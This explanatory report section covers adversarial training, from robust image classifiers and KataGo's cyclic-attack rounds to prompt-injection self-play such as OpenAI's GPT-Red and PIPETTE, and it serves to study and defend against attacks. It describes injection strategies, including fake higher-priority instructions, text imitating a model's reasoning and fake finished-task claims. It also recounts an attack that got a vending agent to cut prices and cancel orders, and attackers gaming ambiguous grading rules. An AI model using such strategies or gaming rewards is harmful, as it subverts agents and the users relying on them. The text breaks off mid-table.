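A model can also fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that this can happen under attack. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and weight each patch using a mechanism called attention. In the paper's simplified version, one patch contains a fixed pattern μ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise of size σ. The attacker can change each patch by a distance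 of up to τ.

If the pattern is strong enough compared with the noise and τ is smaller than the pattern by a sufficient factor, adversarial training can make the robust training loss as small as the developer wants. The robust error on new pictures is then at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant C, so robustness depends on how much of the pattern is left after the attack. If C is 1 and the pattern is four times as large as σ, an attack half the size of the pattern gives a bound of 1.8%, and one three quarters of its size gives 37%. Moderate attacks also stop the attention mechanism from learning. All patches then count about equally and the transformer behaves like a linear model, but it can still generalise well.

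These results don't contradict Rice and colleagues' experiments, because the conditions are so different. In the theorem, every label is correct and the noise is unrelated to the pattern. The number of dimensions must also grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the ratio of training pictures to target loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 pictures and a loss of 0.1 would require 10<sup>12</sup> dimensions per patch. CIFAR-10, by contrast, has far more training pictures than dimensions.

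Earlier theoretical results on whether overfitting is harmful are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that other researchers had proved it can be harmless for adversarially trained linear classifiers and two-layer networks. But Hao and Zhang showed in 2024 that when the noise is not negligible, some regression models that fit the training data become too sensitive to small changes in the input, which makes them easier to attack. So whether overfitting is harmful depends on the data as well as the training method.

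### How much more data and compute can help

If a lack of data is the main problem, more pictures should raise robust accuracy, and they have. In October 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data scored 57.1% under AutoAttack, while the same architecture scored 65.9% with extra photographs. In 2021, that architecture reached 66.1% with computer-generated pictures instead of the extra photographs, and in 2023 a better image generator helped raise this to 70.7%. Other training details also changed, so the pictures may not account for the whole gain.

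Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, with almost every picture used only once, which leaves little opportunity for memorisation. They then fitted formulas such as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

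where L is the loss on test pictures (TRADES's mixture of ordinary and robust loss), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they are. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

With realistic pictures, the best use of extra compute is to increase the number of parameters (N) and the number of pictures (D) at about the same rate, so 100 times as much compute should go into roughly ten times as many of each. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the formula and reached 71.6% with 79 million parameters, beating a 267-million-parameter network that took the same amount of compute and scored 70.7%. Their largest network trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.7%.

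The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with perfectly realistic pictures and unlimited compute. Getting close to that would take around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The best network in the study used a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and each further tenfold increase would add less than two percentage points on average. This extrapolation is very uncertain because it spans nearly nine powers of ten, and a better training method could change the curve.

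Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix because the attack has changed what the picture shows. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. If they had classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer showed anything clearly or now showed a different class. Leaving these out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. The sample is small and not very independent, since all three people were from the research team, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this threat model.

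### The records as of 2026

The table shows the highest robust accuracy of any network published up to each year, from Croce and colleagues' tables as of May 2026. The first figure, for Mądry and colleagues' network, comes from an older version of the RobustBench leaderboard. Attacks can change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Published by the end of | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
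|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 59.7% |
| May 2026 | 73.7% | 59.7% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives higher figures for MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training: 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues list the same networks at 73.1% and 58.9%. They accept results from attacks stronger than AutoAttack, which may explain the difference.

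Progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has slowed, from a gain of more than 20 points between 2018 and 2020 to less than 8 in the following four years. The lack of progress since 2024 is weaker evidence of a limit, because Bunzel found no newer networks on the leaderboard in July 2026. Researchers may have moved on to other problems.

ImageNet probably has more room for improvement. Its leaderboard omits a giant vision transformer, trained on web-scale image data, that reached roughly 71%, 11.4 points above the previous record. Scale also has diminishing returns against other kinds of attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that, for black-box changes and corruptions, ten times as much data reduces the attack success rate by only about 3.2% on average, compared with 13.4% for a model ten times as large.

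Robust networks still do worse on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average accuracy gap of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

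## What have experiments with many rounds found?

The robust image classifiers in the previous section came from the per-step form of adversarial training. Most published experiments with the batch form stop after one to three rounds, but two went much further. In one, a Go program went through nine rounds, and new attackers could still beat it. In the other, a text classifier went through 20 rounds, and its progress began to level off.

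### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better with more search steps per move.

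In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the parameters. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions of KataGo that used more search.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training for the equivalent of only 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

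When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched KataGo, they found a different weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

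The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and beat a KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 when given a two-stone head start.

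### Training on hand-made positions

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the defended program for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps.

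*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) covers further rounds of attack and defence. By December 2023, the developers had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent, and KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Retraining the attacker brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The 92% apparently applies to games in which KataGo's search was limited, since the retrained attacker won 65% of games when KataGo searched for 4,096 steps and 27% when it searched for 65,536.

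Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker, starting from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings. It learned the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explains that the same shape is common in ordinary games and harmless there. The rule almost never matters, and the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule is changed.

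The developers added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 steps, and the retrained cyclic attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new KataGo. The retrained attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 steps, with a larger, oblong ring.

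The table compares these attacks with attacks on a program that Tseng and colleagues themselves defended. The compute column shows the total compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the total used to train the defender.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's share of compute | Attacker's win rate (search steps per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
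| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker 1 | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
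| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker 2 | 9% | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) |

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their own defence, Tseng and colleagues started from the undefended KataGo of June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. In preliminary tests, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when 20% or more of its training data came from games against the attacker, and it improved more slowly against the attack when the share was 5% or less. Once the defender's win rate levelled off, the researchers trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games at a chosen level of search or reached its training limit.

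Every defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 search steps, though few reached 100%. With at least 16 steps, each one also typically beat all the earlier attackers, because its training data still included games from every previous round. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned to keep the old games, but doing so prevents cycling in Balcan and colleagues' linear game. The attackers lost their old data in every round, yet they too could usually beat all the earlier defenders, so neither side was cycling.

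The last defender still lost 42% of games to the ninth attacker at 65,536 steps per move. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended KataGo it started from when both used 4,096 steps per move.

| Round | Training the defender (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) | Most search the attacker faced in training (steps per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
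| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | – |

Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders. The figure of 26% for the ninth attacker seems to contradict this because it compares different totals. The defender's 28,296 GPU-days include 21,681 for KataGo's original training and 6,332 for the attackers it trained against. The attacker's 7,337 include all its predecessors. An outsider can therefore beat a finished program with much less compute than it took to build, but a developer who repeatedly attacks and retrains a program uses about 95% of the compute to find attacks.

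The defenders remained vulnerable, although the last column of the table might suggest that they were becoming robust. The attackers in rounds 5 to 8 never progressed beyond 64 search steps, and three of them did poorly even at 16. But the ninth attacker, after a longer run, beat all nine defenders at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had probably got stuck refining the first strategy that somewhat worked. A developer who stopped after the eighth round because the attacks were failing would have stopped too early.

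They also trained two new attackers against the final defender, without access to the intermediate defenders, and both used cyclic attacks. The first started from the early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings. After 500 GPU-days, it won over 60% of games at 256 steps, sooner than the original attacker learned to beat the undefended KataGo. It eventually won 81% at 512 steps, with just under 5% of the defender's compute. The second, which began its games by passing several times, won 91%.

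With 4,096 steps of search, however, these attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, and further training had stopped helping. The nine rounds clearly made the program harder to attack when it searches deeply. It is difficult to say how much harder, because progress in training an attacker is unpredictable. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

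### Why the repairs did not carry over

All nine attackers used a ring, but the details varied. The second put a very large group inside it. The seventh and eighth used inner groups with kos, where the players can take turns recapturing a single stone. The ninth settled on a small diamond. The defence is always to capture the inner group before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues write that a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. But the defenders had to learn each version separately, which suggests that retraining never taught them the general rule.

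KataGo's developer gives a likely reason in the same comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in many ways, including their size, how solidly their stones connect, how many empty points surround each group, and whether the inner group can survive. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten features with only two settings each would give 1,024 kinds of ring. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but self-play explores them thoroughly and rarely produces rings. The developer expects any one attacker to find one or two of the resulting flaws, more or less by chance, and then exploit them without looking for others. In terms of the covering argument, each repair reaches only a short distance, and each round reveals only one or two flaws to repair.

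KataGo's developer had earlier suggested a different cause. The program's network is convolutional, meaning that it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 steps per move. A retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 steps. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 steps. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines the two designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, this hybrid is more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but it also misjudges some cyclic positions.

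That leaves self-play as the most likely cause. If a program only plays opponents that share its misjudgement, training does little to correct it. All the attacks described here predate KataGo's newer, stronger networks, including two released in March and April 2026.

### People attacking a text classifier

The other long experiment concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage of text. Nie, Williams and colleagues had already run three rounds of attacks on this task in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). Paid workers saw a passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither) and wrote a statement that fitted the label but fooled the model. Other workers then checked the label. The share of statements that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was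 8.6% in the third. The average time per success rose from 199 seconds to 355, then fell to 284.

Adversarial training can't account for all of the improvement, because Nie and colleagues changed several things at once. For the second round, they used a stronger model, added another ordinary dataset, and picked at random from several copies of the model at each turn, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. In the third round, they added news, fiction and other sources to the Wikipedia passages. The new sources probably explain why the task became slightly easier for the workers, since the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell further, to 6.9%.

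In their data, training on one round's attacks also helped little against the next round's. BERT, the language model they had attacked in the first round, scored 32.6% on the second round's test after training on the first round's data, while guessing would score 33%. After they added the second round's data, it scored 45.2% on that test but only 33.4% on the third round's.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when the rounds continue. They kept the task small so that they could run 20 rounds, about one a day. All the statements were about the same ten paragraphs, and the model only had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model and passed a check by other workers. The researchers then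 trained the model further on all the statements collected so far.

At the same time, the researchers collected two comparison datasets of the same size, one from workers attacking a model that never changed and the other from workers writing statements without seeing any model. The researchers tested all the resulting models on about 1,000 statements that they and other specialists had written without trying to fool a model.

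For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results, possibly because small sets of varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from. By the end, the model trained against continually updated attacks made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other model. Each adversarial example cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still found the adversarial examples better value.

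The fooling rate, the share of statements that fooled the current model but that other people labelled correctly, fell over the rounds. It stayed roughly constant for the workers who attacked the unchanging model, so the decline reflects a better model rather than tired or careless workers. The workers also had to write more complicated sentences as the model improved. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on held-out statements was beginning to level off. People scored 93.2% on the specialists' test, so the model still had many mistakes to correct when its accuracy began to level off.

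### Changing the attack in every round

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a task where even rare failures matter. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to block any continuation of a story that injures a character. They ran three rounds, each with a different kind of attack:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand, which gave 1,492 for training.
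- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases of attacks that the classifier let through.
- Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904.

After adversarial training, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The failures they found also tended to be milder, with injuries implied more often than described. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they could still construct examples with direct injuries.

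On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after the three rounds. It missed so few before training that this test could hardly have shown an improvement, but the result shows that the training did no obvious harm. The classifier was also very cautious, rejecting about a quarter of harmless continuations.

As in Go, the retrained model resisted attacks developed against earlier versions. Attacks developed against the final classifier worked almost as well on those earlier versions, so most of its remaining failures had been there from the start.

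### Why one series levelled off

The text experiment approached a plateau and the Go experiment did not, probably mainly because the text task was smaller. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 checked examples for each of their ten paragraphs, and tested the model on the same paragraphs. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and a skilled attacker can steer the game towards positions the defender has never learned to judge. The text model's gains also disappeared outside its small task. On two other NLI test sets, the model from the 20th round did no better than the models trained on the comparison data, or than the model they had all started from.

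The attackers also differed. In the text experiment, 121 people contributed their own ideas, and every round produced hundreds of different statements. A Go attacker plays a huge number of games, but most of them repeat a single strategy, so a round adds much less variety than the amount of data suggests. The Go attacker also trains for hundreds of GPU-days against a target that doesn't change, while a worker moves on after ten statements.

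The two teams measured success differently. The specialists' test for the text model did not involve any attack, and the model's score could level off even if a determined attacker would still have found many failures. Tseng and colleagues tested their defender against newly trained attackers. If they had counted only games against the original attacker and the first eight trained after it, the defender would have lost just a few percent, and the nine rounds would have looked like a success.

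Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any known attack takes relatively little compute. Their defender needed an average of 31 GPU-days per round, but each attacker needed 568. Training 100 attackers would therefore take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than twice as much as KataGo's original training, and nobody knows whether 100 would be enough. They recommend looking for ways to produce varied attacks with less compute. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, which might expose weaknesses such as the ring without a dedicated attacker, or letting the defender keep learning while someone searches for an exploit.

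## Does adversarial training of large language models settle?

OpenAI now trains language models using a population of opponents and a defender that keeps learning, the two changes that Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go. Earlier work was simpler. In 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released HarmBench, a set of tests for jailbreaks, and a training method that maintained a pool of GCG attacks and kept optimising them as the model learned. The trained model resisted GCG well, but attacks written in ordinary prose by another language model still often worked. In the same year, a method called SEAS ran an attacker model against a target model for three rounds and trained both models on the results of each round.

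In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without separate rounds. The model plays both attacker and defender, and reinforcement learning updates it as it plays. They proved that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, but they did not prove that training reaches one.

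### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns from the same kind of self-play on a much larger scale. OpenAI built its training scenarios from ordinary tasks that it already used to train its production models, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender model, a place where the attack will go (such as the body of one email), and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address.
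2. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises. It can do this a limited number of times before it submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model, for example by altering something that a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
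4. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

The trial runs in step 2 matter a lot. In a test with an attacker that wasn't learning, revising one attack over several queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

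The defender's reward depends on finishing the task because a model can resist every injection by refusing to do anything. If the defender stops working when it sees suspicious text, neither side earns a reward, so the game is not zero-sum. Robinson's theorem that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium therefore doesn't cover it. For direct injections, the rewards are often symmetric, so that part of the training is closer to zero-sum.

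GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning OpenAI applies to a recent GPT-5 model after pretraining, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has described. The production model, GPT-5.6, was not one of GPT-Red's opponents during that run. It trained only on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, so it never faced an attacker that was still learning.

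### Strategies that appear and get patched

To see how self-play behaves over time, OpenAI ran smaller experiments on direct injections, with one of its smaller GPT-5 models as the defender. The attack success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a strategy that worked, then fell as the defender learned to resist it and the attacker moved on to another. Early strategies were simple, such as a message posing as a higher-priority instruction. Later ones were more elaborate, including text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats it as a conclusion it has already reached.

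Rises and dips could be a sign of cycling, as in the linear game where each refit undoes the last. To check, OpenAI played attackers and defenders saved at different stages against each other. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones, so they hadn't lost their old skills. The defenders' robustness on held-out tests also climbed fairly steadily. The nine rounds of Go showed the same pattern. This is good evidence of progress, but training hasn't converged while new strategies keep appearing.

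The defenders improved fastest, and ended up most robust, when the attacker was also being trained. They improved less against an attacker that only followed a prompt, even if it could test its attacks on the defender before submitting them. When only the attacker was trained, it became better at beating the defender it trained against, but worse at beating others and more prone to mode collapse, in which it reuses a few successful strategies in new wording.

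### Why many defenders helped

Mode collapse was also common in OpenAI's first self-play experiments, which used a single defender. Once an attacker finds a strategy that beats its only opponent, searching for a second one takes effort and brings no extra reward. The defender then trains on many versions of one attack and learns little about others.

Training an attacker against a group of defenders changes which behaviour is rewarded. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different one of three strategies. An attacker that always uses the same strategy succeeds a third of the time. One that tests its opponent before choosing can succeed every time, so the attacker is now rewarded for knowing all three strategies and being able to tell which is needed.

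OpenAI tested whether this happened by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, so the attacker had adapted its attacks to its opponents. How well this method works still depends on which defenders are in the group. If all nine shared a weakness, the attacker could exploit it every time and would gain nothing from finding other attacks. If they shared a strength, the attacker might never learn the attacks needed to test a model that lacked it.

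### What the scores for GPT-5.6 count

In its most quoted result, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Both figures are for attacks on GPT-5.1, an older model whose training included no attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The scenarios differed from those GPT-Red had trained on and came from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

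Much of the gap seems to come from being able to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, prompted but not specially trained, did about as well as the people when it couldn't test its attacks first, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions that people may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red's attacks also work outside simulations. The company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, with an AI agent that sets prices and takes orders by chat. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

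GPT-5.6's results vary greatly with the test. OpenAI put the rate for indirect injections at just under 4%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the other two models in the series.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What is new to the model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The environments | 0.05% of attempts |
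| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | The individual attacks | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | The scenarios; GPT-Red adapts its attacks to the model | 3.77% of attempts (Sol) |
| Successful indirect injections held back from training | Stronger attacks, new datasets, or all coding tasks | 11% to just under 50% |
| People's attacks from the 2025 competition | The attackers, but not the attacks' age | 0% |

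The fourth row is the hardest test of whether the training generalises. OpenAI measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and left agentic coding out of training altogether. GPT-5.6's robustness to these unseen attacks still rose during training, to between 50% and 89% depending on the test. The attacks were chosen because they had worked before, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they are far above 0.05%.

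The 84% for GPT-5.1 and the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 aren't comparable, because the first is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded and the second is the share of all attempts that succeeded. An attacker who succeeds in a few per cent of attempts can succeed in a much larger share of scenarios by trying repeatedly, so the figures don't show that GPT-5.6 is 22 times as robust as GPT-5.1.

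None of the tests in the table used a new attacker that adapted to the finished model. GPT-Red adapts, but it also generated the training attacks. The competitors were a separate source of attacks, but they wrote them for earlier models. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 resisted most old injections but few new ones, which is a reason to give the 0% in the last row little weight.

Some failures may be impossible to remove. GPT-Red's predecessors learned to exploit ambiguous rules. For example, when the instructions banned symbols and the grading code counted Chinese characters as symbols, they asked for a reply in Chinese. OpenAI acknowledges that errors in labels and rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible for any model. Zero failures can therefore be the wrong target, as with the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures.

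OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not refuse more legitimate requests. The paper still states that robustness "remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks through images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. OpenAI expects the process to continue, with each more robust model helping to train a stronger attacker, which will help train the next model.

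### When a more successful attacker teaches less

OpenAI chooses its attackers partly by how often they succeed. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker's success rate can be a poor guide to how much a defender will learn from it. The study compared two published methods for training an attacker, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It used 560 pairs of tasks, each pairing something the user wants with something the attacker wants. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 385 pairs (68.75%) and RL-Hammer on 187 (33.39%). PISmith also produced more successful attacks for the defender to train on, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

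He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks with reinforcement learning, and tested both copies on 40 new task pairs with three kinds of attack that were not used in training. They counted the result for whichever attack worked best. Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence, although PISmith had been twice as successful an attacker as RL-Hammer. Attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 pairs (47.5%) against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 11 (27.5%) against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

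The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. If the two copies were equally robust and their results independent, a gap of eight pairs or more would still occur about one time in ten. In the other three comparisons, which used a different model, a different training method or both, the gap was only one or two pairs, and in one of them PISmith's attacks produced the better defence. The experiment does show that doubling an attacker's success rate doesn't reliably help the defender.

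Mode collapse is a plausible explanation. Both methods reward variety, but they measure it by the text of the attacks. RL-Hammer can reward attacks whose wording or overall meaning differs from the others, and its developers found that the attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages less predictable wording, but relaxes this once attacks start to succeed. An attacker can therefore use one strategy on hundreds of tasks, and training a defender on all the resulting attacks fixes only the weakness that strategy exploits.

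This also helps reconcile the finding with OpenAI's result that attackers that learn produce the best defenders. RL-Hammer and PISmith trained against a fixed model, so a successful strategy kept working. In self-play, the defender learns to resist that strategy, and the attacker has to find another.

### Paying for new strategies

PIPETTE keeps the target fixed and changes the reward instead. After each successful attack, a language model describes in general terms how the text diverted the agent from its task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, and PIPETTE looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the lists:

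$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\,\|X-D\,\Gamma\|^2+\alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_1$$

Each column of X is one description, each column of D is one basic strategy, and Γ contains the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term penalises poor reproductions of X. The second penalises large entries in Γ, which pushes most entries to zero, so each description uses only a few strategies. Two of the strategies the method found were pretending the user's task is already finished and presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.

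When the attacker produces a new attack, another language model grades how well the known strategies explain it, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The reward for novelty is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{success}\times(1-\text{explained})$$

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack that the known strategies explain almost fully, at 0.9, earns 0.1. One that they explain poorly, at 0.2, earns 0.8. Nonsense that fails earns nothing, however original it is. The attacker also keeps the ordinary reward for succeeding.

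PIPETTE regularly rebuilds the set of strategies, because with a fixed set the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it forever. It keeps the old strategies in the set because the attacker could otherwise return to them and earn the novelty reward again, which would be another way for training to cycle.

The same grading also measures mode collapse. He and colleagues took each attacker's successes up to a given point in training, extracted the strategies, and graded how well these explained a separate collection of attacks. For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20. For PISmith's, it stagnated or drifted down after the first 50 of 250 steps. For PIPETTE's, it reached about 0.60. The two older attackers kept adding successes to the training set long after they had stopped adding strategies, so a developer who watched only the number of successful attacks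 would not have noticed that the strategies had stopped.

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the most robust model in all four comparisons. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, new attacks succeeded on 8 of the 40 pairs after training on PIPETTE's attacks, compared with 11 and 19 after training on the other two sets. But PIPETTE's attacker had the highest success rate of the three, 70.54%, and supplied the most attacks, so these results don't isolate the effect of variety. He et al. acknowledge this and add that nobody has checked the grading model's scores against human judgement.

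### Results under adaptive attack

A defender model trained to copy recorded safe behaviour often becomes too cautious. After such training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

PIPETTE's defender instead learns by reinforcement, with a reward for checking in its reasoning whether a document contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on every token it produces. The trainer compares how likely the token would have been with a note to ignore the injection and with a note to obey it. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the token's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, before some adjustments. If they are reversed, the reward is about -1.1. This feedback identifies which part of a failed attempt was wrong, which a single score for the whole attempt would not do.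 After training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

He and colleagues tested the results with two automated searches that rewrite an attack up to about 250 times in response to what the agent does. One explores a tree of variations and drops the weakest branches, and the other evolves new attacks from earlier ones. The table shows the number of task pairs, out of 40, on which each search succeeded. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier methods that also train the model to resist injections.

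| Model | Training against injections | Tree search | Breeding search |
|---|---|---|---|
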